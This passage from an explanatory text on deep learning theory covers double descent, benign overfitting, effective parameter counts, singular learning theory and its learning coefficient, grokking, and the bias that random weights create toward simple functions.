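With 10,000 weights, noise does as little harm as it does with 100, but the model has missed most of what it should have learned. The error falls a second time in this example because noise does less harm, but it never gets as low as it was at 100 weights. In the digit experiment, by contrast, additional waves gave a better description of the same images. Belkin and colleagues attribute this improvement to smoothness. A larger set of waves contains smoother functions that still fit the data exactly, and the minimum-norm rule selects them. In their illustration with ten points on a line, the norm, after rescaling for the number of features, was about 695 for the exact fit with 40 random ReLU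 features and about 159 for the visibly smoother fit with 4,000.

The formulas also imply that extra data can make predictions worse. With 1,100 weights and a signal as strong as the noise, the total excess error rises from about 1.4σ² with 500 examples to about 10σ² with 1,000, because the additional examples bring the model close to its threshold. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this case, in which the number of weights stays fixed and the number of examples varies.

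Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues extended the finding to modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). According to *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), their main experiment trained versions of the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, with 15 per cent of the labels deliberately wrong. The test error peaked at the sizes that could barely fit the training set. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed replacing the number of weights with an effective model complexity, roughly the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit almost exactly. They conjectured that the peak comes where this number equals n. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network can pass through the peak during a single run.

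Kubo and colleagues altered 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained three fully connected networks. The largest, with six hidden layers, learned the correctly labelled images in the first 100 epochs. It then began to learn the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling again. All three networks ended up fitting the wrong labels about equally well, but only the largest had a second fall in test loss. How closely a network fits wrong labels therefore does not determine how much they harm its performance on test data.

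### When fitting noise does no harm

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) studied when the minimum-norm fit can match its training data exactly, including the noise, and still predict almost as well as the best possible weights. They called this benign overfitting. Whether it happens depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread across directions.

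Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, from largest to smallest. In the table above they were all 1. After setting aside the j largest, two effective ranks describe the rest:

r_j = (sum of λᵢ for i > j) / λ_{j+1},

R_j = (sum of λᵢ for i > j)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > j).

If m remaining variances are equal, both ranks are m. If a few dominate, both are small. Now let j* be the smallest j for which r_j is at least a constant times n. As long as j* is well below n, the excess error due to noise is, up to constants,

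σ²( j*/n + n/R_{j*} ).

The first term is the usual error from estimating j* coefficients. The second is the error from fitting the noise with all the other directions, and it is small when there are many of them and their variances are similar.

Suppose that n = 1,000, ten directions have variance 1, and another million have variance 0.00001 each. Then r₁₀ is a million, while r₀ to r₉ are at most 20, so j* = 10. The two terms are 0.01σ² and 0.001σ². Regression on the ten important directions alone would give an error from noise of about 0.01σ², so a million superfluous weights and a perfect fit to the noise increase that error by only about a tenth.

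The small directions can do this because any two inputs are almost perpendicular along them. Each input has a squared length of 10 in these directions, but the product of two different inputs there is about 0.01. Weights along them can therefore raise the prediction at one training input by 1 while changing the prediction at any other input by about 0.001. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier in the previous section had the same structure. The small directions also absorb some of the true signal, which shrinks the ten important weights by about 1 per cent in this example. If the million variances added up to 1,000 instead of 10, those weights would shrink by about half.

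Benign overfitting thus requires many more unimportant directions than examples, with a total variance that is small compared with n. This condition is narrow when there are infinitely many directions. For variances proportional to j^−α·(ln(j + 1))^−β, Bartlett and colleagues found that overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, when the variances fall barely fast enough to have a finite sum. The condition is much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. Adding a little noise of equal variance to every coordinate is then enough, even if the variances of the original data fall exponentially, provided that the noise is not exponentially small.

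Both the theorem and the example treat the inputs as given. The last layer of a network is a linear model, but training also changes the features it receives, and therefore the variances on which the condition depends.

### Two ways of adding parameters

Belkin and colleagues also found double descent outside neural networks, in decision trees and boosting. Curth and colleagues repeated these experiments and the one on random Fourier features, and concluded that none of them contradicts the classical U-shape.

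A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, by a series of yes-or-no questions, and predicts the average outcome in each leaf. A tree cannot have more leaves than there are training examples, so Belkin and colleagues went beyond that point by averaging several full-sized trees and counting all their leaves as parameters. The horizontal axis of their graph therefore tracks the number of leaves in a single tree up to the peak in error, and the number of trees after it. When Curth and colleagues increased the number of leaves with the number of trees fixed, the error fell and then either rose or levelled off. When they increased the number of trees with the leaves fixed, the error only fell. They could move the peak or remove it by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

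The boosting experiment has the same structure. Boosting adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Belkin and colleagues added trees until the training error was near zero and then averaged several boosted models.

In the regression on random waves, the switch is harder to see because the experimenter only ever adds waves, but the two-step description of the minimum-norm fit shows it. Up to 10,000 waves, each new wave adds a coefficient to fit. After that, the number of fitted coefficients stays at 10,000, and each new wave only improves the coordinates. Curth and colleagues separated the two effects by fitting a chosen number of principal coordinates computed from a larger number of waves. The error followed a U-shaped curve as they added coefficients, and fell as they added surplus waves. By alternating between the two, they produced several peaks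 where they chose. They also obtained a second descent in models that never fitted the training data exactly, so a second descent does not require reaching the interpolation threshold.

### The effective number of parameters

To compare such models on one scale, Curth and colleagues used the fact that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, f(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ. Over any set of M inputs, they define the effective number of parameters as

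(n/M) × the sum over those inputs of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)².

A nearest-neighbour rule gives each of m neighbours the weight 1/m, so its effective number is n/m, or 40 with a thousand flats and 25 neighbours. For ordinary least squares with k < n, the formula gives exactly k on the training inputs. In the one-point example, the weight on the outcome is 1 at the training input and 0.8 at the new input (2, 1), so the effective numbers are 1 and 0.64 respectively.

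The effective number depends on which inputs go into the formula. Once a model fits its training data exactly in the regression experiment, its prediction at each training input is that input's own outcome, so the effective number on the training inputs is n however many weights there are. On new inputs, it can fall as weights are added. In the example with normal inputs, it is 1,000 times the value in the table's noise column, so it rises to about 10,000 near the threshold and falls back to 111 at 10,000 weights, the same as at 100 weights. Curth and colleagues found that the effective number on new inputs rose up to the switch and then fell in all three of their experiments. When they plotted test error against it, the second descent ran back towards lower effective numbers, and the curves became U-shaped.

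The effective number is a better measure than the number of weights, but it does not explain all of the error. For fixed s(x), the variance that noise causes in a prediction is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of s(x). The effective number is therefore a rescaled variance, and we would expect it to follow a peak caused by noise. It does not measure error from missed signal. The table's rows for 100 and 10,000 weights have the same effective number but very different errors.

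The distinction between training inputs and new ones may also explain why classical statisticians overlooked double descent. Curth (2024) points out in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that much of their theory measured error at the original inputs with freshly drawn outcomes. At those inputs, every exact fit has the same expected squared error, 2σ², half from noise in the training outcomes and half from noise in the new ones, so no second descent can appear. Belkin and colleagues had suggested other reasons, including the small, fixed sets of features in classical regression and the routine use of smoothing in nonparametric statistics.

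### From trees and waves to networks

Curth and colleagues deliberately left out neural networks, whose predictions are not obviously weighted sums of the training outcomes. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) approximated them as such sums. During a single small step of gradient descent, each prediction changes almost linearly with the network's weights, and for squared loss that change is a linear combination of the training outcomes and the current predictions. Adding up the changes from every training step gives approximate values for s(x), and from these an effective number of parameters.

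They applied this to networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As the width increased, the effective number of parameters on the training inputs kept rising. On test inputs, it fell once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data exactly, which was also when the test error began its second descent. By this measure, at least, larger networks did not learn functions that were more complex on new images.

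The effective number of parameters on new inputs also falls in networks, though this has been shown only for small ones so far. The separation between two ways of adding parameters has not yet been extended to networks, because widening a hidden layer adds features and trainable weights at once, and Jeffares and colleagues did not split the two. Their approximation also needs small learning steps. Computing it requires tracking gradients for every training and test example throughout training, which probably takes too much computation for very large networks.

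### Measuring size by the norm

If the minimum-norm rule drives the second descent, it may be better to plot test error against the norm than against the number of weights. Wang and colleagues derived how the two are related in linear regression and in models with random features. For random features beyond the threshold, the test error of the minimum-norm fit increases linearly with its squared norm. Adding features lowers both, so the same results show a second descent when error is plotted against the number of weights, but a rising line when it is plotted against the squared norm.

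The resulting curve has two branches and no double descent. A small model and a very large one can have the same norm, and the large one then has the lower error. The norm therefore predicts the error only if one also knows which side of the threshold the model is on. A smaller norm also does not always mean a lower error. In linear regression with equally important directions and a strong signal, the error beyond the threshold first falls and then rises as the norm increases, because the fits with the smallest norms miss most of the signal, as in the last row of the table. Wang and colleagues say they do not claim that the norm is the best measure of capacity.

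### How often the peak appears in practice

Most practitioners never see the peak, and Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that it is generally absent from the large studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. They think the likely reason is regularisation, whether explicit or through early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the noise. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports the effect in convolutional networks, ResNets and transformers trained without early stopping or regularisation. According to *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), adding wrong labels makes the peak higher and moves it towards larger networks, but a peak is not a universal feature of deep learning.

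Some models may be too small to fit their training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network would need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet exactly, one for each pairing of image and class, which was more than many ImageNet networks had. The estimate seems too high for deep networks, because Zhang and colleagues' Inception network fitted 95 per cent of random ImageNet labels with far fewer weights. The section on scaling laws covers whether large language models have more weights than they need to fit their data.

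### Whether any of this is special to networks

Wilson argues that double descent, benign overfitting and the success of very large models all come from a soft inductive bias, which combines a flexible family of functions with a preference for the simple ones. Wilson also argues that none of these phenomena is mysterious or unique to neural networks.

One example is the penalised polynomial from the first section, where the penalty on the coefficients w_j can be the sum of γʲw_j² with γ > 1. With terms up to order 150, the polynomial gives a reasonable curve for both simple and complicated data, and it can also fit pure noise exactly. It would therefore fit random labels, as networks did in the test that made them look so puzzling. Wilson adds that Bayesian model comparison favours a polynomial of intermediate order, a standard textbook finding, because all the coefficients are treated alike.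 With a built-in preference for low-order terms, the comparison could favour a polynomial of any order.

Wilson's other example is a Gaussian process, a nonparametric method that starts from a probability distribution over functions, usually one that favours smooth functions, and updates it on the data. As Wilson altered more of the CIFAR-10 training labels, the Gaussian process still fitted them all without error, and its accuracy on new images declined steadily instead of collapsing. The probability it assigned to the training labels before seeing them also fell. Unlike the number of weights, this probability differs between real and random labels, and it is closely related to bounds covered in a later section. The example does not meet Bartlett and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires predictions close to the best possible.

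Wilson explains double descent using effective dimensionality, the sum of λ/(λ + α) over the curvatures λ of the loss, where α is a constant. It roughly counts the directions in which the data determine the weights. Effective dimensionality rose up to the threshold and then fell along with the error, both in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 at different widths and in a linear model with weakly informative features. Curth and colleagues had objected earlier that a closely related measure does not fall in linear regression once k exceeds n. They are right about the simplest case, because adding a feature to the data can only raise the nonzero curvatures of squared loss or leave them unchanged. The sum therefore cannot decrease unless something else changes too, such as the scale of the features.

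Other researchers consider the matter unsettled for deep networks. Bartlett and colleagues called it one of the "key mysteries" of deep learning that networks can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict accurately. Kubo and colleagues see no consensus on how this happens when labels are noisy. They found that correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class produced increasingly different activity in the later layers, which might keep memorised errors from affecting predictions on new images. However, their middle-sized network separated the two kinds of image about as well as the largest and showed no second descent.

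Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, also hold that double descent is poorly understood in modern networks, and tried to locate the source of the peak. They compared individually trained convolutional networks with an average over many networks, sampled by a noisy form of gradient descent that approximates a Bayesian method. On CIFAR-10 images with entirely random labels, the best possible test loss is 2.303 nats, achieved by giving all ten classes equal probability. Near the threshold, single networks had a mean loss of 8.659 nats, while the averaged prediction had a loss of 2.303. With 20 per cent of the labels randomised, single networks again had a clear peak and the average did not.

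This suggests that much of the peak comes from using only one of the many fits that the data allow. However, the sampled networks also had an explicit preference for small weights, so the comparison changes two things at once. When 20 per cent of the labels were random, averaging at least 32 ordinary networks without that preference removed the rise in classification error between two widths near the peak. With fully random labels, the loss still rose when the average included 16 networks. Cheng and Spiegel's theory splits an upper bound on the loss into possible causes, but does not predict the height of the peak.

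Their result fits Wilson's view better than their introduction suggests, since Wilson also expects averaging to reduce variance without adding bias. The remaining disagreement is about how much the simple models explain. Because these models can also fit noise perfectly and show a second descent, neither behaviour requires a special property of networks. But networks may do so by a different mechanism, and Wilson accepts that researchers are only beginning to understand how size strengthens a network's preference for simple functions. The polynomial's preference is set explicitly in its loss, and both it and a standard Gaussian process use features fixed in advance. A network learns its features from the data, which Wilson regards as its main distinguishing property.

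## Different weights that give the same function

Even a network with no surplus weights can break the second classical assumption, that different parameter values give different functions. The seven-weight network of the first section computes v₁·tanh(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·tanh(w₂x + b₂) + c. Swapping the two hidden units along with their weights leaves the sum unchanged. A network with h hidden units has h! such orderings, or about 10²⁵⁶⁷ for 1,000 units. Reversing the signs of a unit's three weights also leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Each setting of the small network's weights therefore usually has seven others that give the same function.

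These copies cause few problems for classical theory. They are at separate points in weight space, the loss has the same shape around each, and requiring w₁ > w₂ > 0 would exclude all but one.

Continuous redundancy is more serious. A ReLU unit contributes v·max(0, wx + b), and multiplying w and b by any positive number while dividing v by the same number leaves this contribution unchanged. For example, the settings (w, b, v) = (1, 2, 6) and (3, 6, 2) give the same function, as does every point on a curve that joins them. Tanh units cannot be rescaled in this way, but they become redundant at special settings. In a network with two tanh units, w₂ and b₂ can take any value if v₂ = 0, and only the sum v₁ + v₂ affects the function if both units have the same slope and offset. In both cases, a single hidden unit could compute the same function.

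### Where the classical tools fail

The first section used the Fisher information matrix I as a measure of how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Its entry for the weights θᵢ and θⱼ is

I_ij = E[ (∂ log p/∂θᵢ) · (∂ log p/∂θⱼ) ].

For a numerical output with normal noise of variance 1, the entry Iᵢⱼ of the Fisher information matrix I is the average of (∂f/∂θᵢ)(∂f/∂θⱼ) over the inputs. If moving the weights in some direction u leaves the function unchanged, then Σ uᵢ ∂f/∂θᵢ = 0 at every input, so uᵀIu = 0, and the matrix has less than full rank and no inverse. For the ReLU unit v·max(0, wx), with the weights ordered (w, v), this direction is (w, −v). A model is regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher matrix has full rank everywhere, and singular otherwise. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the Fisher matrix of a layered ReLU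 network lacks full rank at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

Several standard tools depend on the inverse of I:

- The normal approximation gives the estimates a covariance of I⁻¹/n, which does not exist here.
- Standard errors for single weights are the square roots of that matrix's diagonal. In the ReLU example, the data can determine the product vw precisely and still say nothing about v alone.
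- The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds k/n to the average training loss, to correct for the expected gap between training and test loss. The derivation of that gap in the first section used I⁻¹.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compares models by n·L_n(θ̂) + (k/2) log n, where L_n is the average training loss. It approximates the negative logarithm of the evidence, which is the probability that a model gives to the data when averaged over a prior distribution φ(θ) on its weights. The explanatory post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* goes through the derivation. Near its minimum, the loss is replaced by a quadratic, which turns the evidence into

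exp(−n·L_n(θ̂)) · φ(θ̂) · (2π/n)^(k/2) / √(det I).

The factor n^(−k/2) produces the penalty (k/2) log n. If the matrix I lacks full rank, its determinant is zero and the expression is infinite, although the true evidence is finite. Deep networks have such a large k that one would almost never choose them by the BIC, but Murfet and colleagues point out that the formula does not cover these models.

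An obvious correction is to count only the directions that are not redundant. Rescaling accounts for only one redundant direction per ReLU unit, so a network with 786,001 weights and 1,000 ReLU units still has 785,001 directions left to count. Larger reductions are possible only at special settings of the weights, where several kinds of redundancy occur together, and there the number of flat directions is no longer a reliable guide.

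### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to replace the classical results for such models. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which starts from the prior φ(θ) and reweights each setting of θ by the probability it gives to the data. Predictions are averages over the resulting posterior distribution.

Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. In a regular model, these settings fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε in each of k directions, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(k/2). Watanabe showed that, for a smooth enough (analytic) loss, the volume near the minimum always has the form

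V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When m = 1, halving a small tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a good enough setting.

If some setting gives the true distribution, two results follow for large n. The free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the evidence, is

F_n = n·L_n(θ*) + λ log n + smaller terms,

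and the expected excess loss of the Bayesian prediction on new data is λ/n. In a regular model λ = k/2, so these become the BIC and the classical k/(2n). In a singular model λ can be much smaller.

The free energy can also be calculated for separate regions of weight space, each with its own loss and λ, and the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. Suppose one region contains a simple solution with λ = 5, and another contains a more accurate solution with λ = 15 and a loss 0.01 nats lower. The more accurate solution's region has the lower free energy once 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples. With fewer examples, the simple solution's region has more posterior probability despite its higher loss.

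The λ/n result applies to predictions averaged over weight settings. Murfet and colleagues stress that the error of a single fitted setting, such as the maximum-likelihood one, also shrinks as 1/n, but with a constant that is generally larger than λ. In their experiments with small ReLU networks, averaging over only the weights of the last layers gave better predictions than the single best setting. When they used the quadratic approximation to compute the average, the errors were at least ten times as large as with the other methods.

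### A model with two weights

The smallest example is f(x) = abx when the true function is zero. Let the noise have variance 1, let the inputs have a mean square of 1, and let a and b lie between −1 and 1. The excess loss is then ½a²b², which is zero on both axes of the (a, b) plane. The Fisher matrix has rank 1 on the axes except at the origin, where it has rank 0. Using the rank at the origin to count effective parameters would give zero, even though moving from there to a point off the axes changes the function.

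The loss is within ε of its minimum when |ab| ≤ δ, where δ = √(2ε). The share of the square that meets this condition is

δ·(1 + log(1/δ)).

Since δ is proportional to ε^(1/2), λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with two weights, f(x₁, x₂) = ax₁ + bx₂, has an excess loss of ½(a² + b²) if the inputs are independent and of the same size. The weight settings within the tolerance form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1.

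| Tolerance ε, nats | Share of settings, abx | Share of settings, ax₁ + bx₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 5.6% | 0.0079% |
| 0.0000005 | 0.79% | 0.000079% |

When the tolerance is made 100 times smaller, only 1 per cent of the regular model's good settings remain, compared with about a seventh of the singular model's.

In this model λ is 1/2 for any true line cx, because only the product ab matters. The crossing at c = 0 affects only the multiplicity. For a single tanh unit, v·tanh(wx), λ depends on the true function. If the true function is such a curve with v and w both nonzero, the data determine both weights up to a sign, and λ = 1. If the true function is zero, the loss near the origin is close to that of abx, and λ = 1/2. Murfet and colleagues found the same tendency in a family of small networks, where λ rose with the complexity of the true function.

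### Estimating λ in trained networks

Exact values are known for only a few kinds of model. For others, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined λ for the neighbourhood of one trained setting θ* and proposed a way to estimate it. Starting at θ*, the method takes small gradient steps on random batches of data, adds random noise to every step, and pulls the weights back towards θ* so that they stay nearby. The estimate is

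λ̂ = (n/log n) · (average loss along the way − loss at θ*).

In a regular model with k weights, noise of the prescribed strength raises the average loss by (log n)/(2n) per weight, so the formula gives k/2. Directions that do not affect the loss add nothing to the estimate. With 50,000 examples, a rise of 0.01 nats in the average loss gives an estimate of about 46.

Lau and colleagues applied this estimate to ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most of the training losses fell to nearly zero. The estimate can therefore differ between networks that fit their training data equally well.

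No one knows the true λ for large language models, so researchers can only check estimates of it indirectly. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared the estimates with how far they could compress models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion weights, before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. This supports the estimates as a relative measure but does not confirm their absolute size.

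Researchers can check estimates of λ on deep linear networks, because mathematicians have worked out its exact value for them. These networks have several layers but no activation functions, so they compute only linear functions, yet their weights are highly redundant. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested five sampling methods on such networks with up to about 100 million weights. Every method estimated λ correctly on average at some step size, but many runs of the basic method broke down at those step sizes. Two methods that adapt the step size to each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by λ.

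The errors also depended on the weights being measured. The basic method gave values that were too low at the most redundant weight settings and accurate at more typical ones, where the adaptive methods gave values that were too high. On a small transformer, the basic method could return plausible but wrong values without warning, whereas the adaptive method that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend failed visibly when the step was too large. They also showed that deep linear networks violate the conditions required by the usual convergence proofs, so no theory yet explains why the estimates work as well as they do. Choosing the sampling settings still takes some trial and error. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes tuning them until sampling was stable at every stage of training, and leaves the robustness of that procedure to future work.

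Even a regular model can give a misleading estimate. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to inputs between −1 and 1 and obtained values below half the degree. The likely reason is that high powers of x are almost indistinguishable on this interval, so the loss is nearly flat in many directions, and with 500 examples the method cannot distinguish these from exactly flat ones. Lakkapragada instead attributes the low values to different coefficients giving the same function on the restricted inputs. That cannot be right, because two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere. Treating nearly flat directions as flat may even be useful for judging predictions from limited data, but it means that the estimate is not always the λ of the theorems.

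### Delayed generalisation

Grokking is a natural test of λ. A network first memorises the training data and later learns a solution that generalises. Both solutions have the same number of weights and fit the training data, so weight count and training loss cannot distinguish them, but λ might.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained networks to add numbers modulo a prime p. The networks had one hidden layer of K units that square their inputs. The main experiment used p = 53, K = 1,024 and 100 random starting points. The estimate of λ, calculated from training data alone, rose to a peak while the networks could answer only the training questions. It then fell as accuracy on new questions rose, although training accuracy barely changed. The average curvature of the loss, a more traditional measure, followed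 the estimate until the networks had generalised but then rose while the estimate kept falling.

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ in these networks. For a typical solution that has learned the rule, λ = ½K(3p − 1), which is 80,896 in the main experiment. This is less than 1 per cent below half the number of weights (81,408), and the difference comes entirely from rescaling each hidden unit. For a memorising solution, the formula gives at most ½pK, or 27,136. The two values are not comparable, because the second formula treats the first layer's weights as frozen and counts only the others, so the lower value does not show that memorising is the simpler solution. The evidence that λ falls during grokking therefore comes from the measured estimates. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network can have a lower λ than the typical value.

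The size of the change in λ is a poor guide to when grokking will happen. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on the same kind of addition, 168 of which grokked, and tested whether the logarithm of the grokking delay depended linearly on the change in free energy. The slope had the predicted sign, but the fit was weak. In a second set of small models, the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. Lakkapragada also mentions a comparison on sine waves in which a wide network that memorised had a lower λ than a linear model that generalised. A lower λ therefore does not by itself identify the better predictor when the models have different architectures.

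### A dimension that falls as networks grow

In experiments by Cullen and colleagues, the final λ grew in proportion to the width of the network, even though networks of every width generalised. So λ does not explain why larger networks predict as well as small ones or better. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) propose the Riemannian dimension, a measure that can shrink as networks get wider.

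The dimension is a sum of contributions from all layers, each calculated from the activations that the layer receives. If a layer has d_in inputs and d_out outputs, and the training data vary substantially along only r directions of its input, it contributes roughly (d_in + d_out)·r, ignoring logarithmic factors. The threshold for substantial variation depends on a chosen precision and on how strongly later layers can amplify a difference. The generalisation gap is at most about the square root of the dimension divided by n. Like the effective number of parameters in the previous section, the dimension describes the trained network rather than everything the architecture could compute.

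Li and Xu trained fully connected networks of increasing width on MNIST and ResNets of increasing depth on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Weights, millions | Riemannian dimension, millions | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 5.96 | 64.3 | 2.05 |
| MNIST, width 512 | 8.43 | 53.2 | 1.86 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 114.9 | 48.0 | 2.10 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 | 8.80 | 7.52 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 | 9.99 | 6.95 |
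| ResNet-56 | 0.85 | 5.20 | 6.37 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.72 | 2.58 | 5.76 |

The dimension fell by a quarter on MNIST while the number of weights grew nineteenfold. In the widest network, the last few hidden layers used only 12 to 15 of their 4,096 input directions. On CIFAR-10, the dimension rose from ResNet-20 to ResNet-32 and then fell to less than a third of its ResNet-20 value.

The trend in the dimension is more informative than its value. The dimension exceeds the number of weights in every network except the widest one on MNIST. With all constants set to 1, the resulting bound on the generalisation gap is about 28 for that network and 7 for ResNet-110, which is too large to be informative for either. On MNIST, the gap also shows no clear trend that the fall in dimension could explain.

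The ResNet figures need particular caution. The theorem covers fully connected networks, whereas ResNets have connections that carry signals past some layers. Li and Xu measured amplification by multiplying the largest factors by which each later layer's weights can stretch a signal. If that product leaves out the bypassing connections, it can be much too small in a deep ResNet. This might explain why the method found no substantial directions in most layers of ResNet-110, including its input. The version of the bound that uses only training data also assumes that new data vary along much the same directions as the training data, and verifying this is an open problem.

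The opposite trends in λ and the Riemannian dimension are compatible. The theoretical λ is defined in the limit as the tolerance approaches zero, where a direction with a tiny effect on the loss counts as much as any other. The Riemannian dimension ignores effects below a finite precision. The two studies also used different tasks and architectures.

### Whether a low λ means the right function

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that singular learning theory does not explain why networks generalise. The theory shows that Bayesian learning comes to favour regions with a low λ, but not why those regions should contain the functions that are right about the world. Which functions have a low λ depends on the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights. The theory's general theorems hold for almost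 any such map.

Skalse gives the example of a degree-4 polynomial whose coefficients are products of weights. The constant is a single weight, the coefficient of x is the product of two, and so on up to five for x⁴. The model is highly redundant because it uses 15 weights to set five coefficients. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest λ among the simple fits to a single data point, so the model would be biased towards it over a less complex function.

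The example does not quite work, because each product, as in the model abx, contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not its true value is zero. λ is therefore 5/2 for every polynomial in the family, and the multiplicity even favours polynomials with more coefficients equal to zero. The general point still holds, though, and a model with one weight is enough to show it. In the model f(x) = (1 + b³)x⁴, setting b = 0 gives the function x⁴. The excess loss there is proportional to b⁶, so λ = 1/6. Setting b = −1 gives the zero function, where the loss is quadratic and λ = 1/2. The model can represent every multiple of x⁴, but its parametrisation favours x⁴ itself for a reason unrelated to data.

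Daniel Murfet, one of the researchers who brought Watanabe's theory to deep learning, accepted much of this in the discussion below Skalse's post. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all, given that the BIC penalises every parameter. Murfet considers existing results far from answering a second question, which is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data that people care about. The theory does reduce this second question to the more specific one of why networks trained on natural data have a low loss, a low λ and a low value of a related quantity, the singular fluctuation. Skalse agreed that this reduction is not trivial, and replied that the first question was never very mysterious from a Bayesian point of view.

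Other replies looked to the structure of networks for the link between low λ and simplicity. If a network with three hidden units generated the data, a network with four has a spare unit, which lowers λ. It has no spare unit if the data came from a network of its own size. Another commenter described a ReLU network that draws a curve out of straight pieces. When two neighbouring pieces lie on the same line, the joint between them can slide along it without changing the function, so simpler curves leave more freedom in the weights. The polynomial has no redundancy of this kind, because its symmetries are much the same everywhere. Skalse thought that low λ and simplicity probably do go together in networks, but that this is an additional fact about their parameter-function map and does not follow from the general theory. The argument from spare units also depends on the assumption that small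 networks describe the world well.

Another objection is that the theorems describe the limit of large n, the number of training examples. Skalse points out that in this limit classical learning theory already guarantees good predictions for any model of finite VC dimension. The puzzle is why networks do well with far fewer examples. Murfet regards the usefulness of the limit as an empirical question. The free-energy formula has worked well in toy models with fairly small samples, but it is not known whether it does so for large language models.

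Critics often add that the theory describes Bayesian learning, whereas people train networks by gradient descent. Skalse does not share this objection, arguing that the two behave similarly in experiments. Murfet thinks the difference is probably larger than Skalse does. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, says that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, though it cites a derivation of gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update.

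Recent work narrows this gap under particular conditions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, modelled the late stages of training as diffusion through a porous material. They concluded that, for reasonable training settings, the weights end up approximately following a Bayesian posterior modified to account for some regions being hard to reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) proves that gradient descent with added random noise drifts among equally good weight settings from less singular regions towards more singular ones, and that the pull grows without limit close to the more singular regions. The proof requires an analytic loss, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

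Skalse's own explanation relies directly on the parameter-function map. On this view, simple functions occupy a far larger share of weight space than complex functions, so even weights drawn at random would usually produce simple ones.

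## The functions that randomly chosen weights produce

The parameter-function map sends many settings of the weights to the same function, so choosing weights uniformly at random can make some functions much more likely than others. For example, suppose a single unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0. If each of the three weights w₁, w₂ and b can be −1, 0 or 1, the 27 settings give 13 different functions. "Always no" comes from 12 settings and "always yes" from four, while each of the other 11 functions, such as "x₁ and x₂", comes from only one. A uniform random choice of weights therefore gives a constant function 59 per cent of the time.

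*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the general mechanism with strings of bits. Suppose every function has a bit description that finishes with an end marker, and a model takes a string of fixed length C but reads it only as far as the first marker. A function with a 20-bit description leaves the other C − 20 bits free, so 2⁻²⁰ of all strings encode it, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a function with a 100-bit description. These fractions do not depend on C, so making the strings longer does not reduce the advantage of short descriptions. The advantage disappears if each string must stop at its marker, because every description then counts exactly once.

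### Random networks with seven inputs

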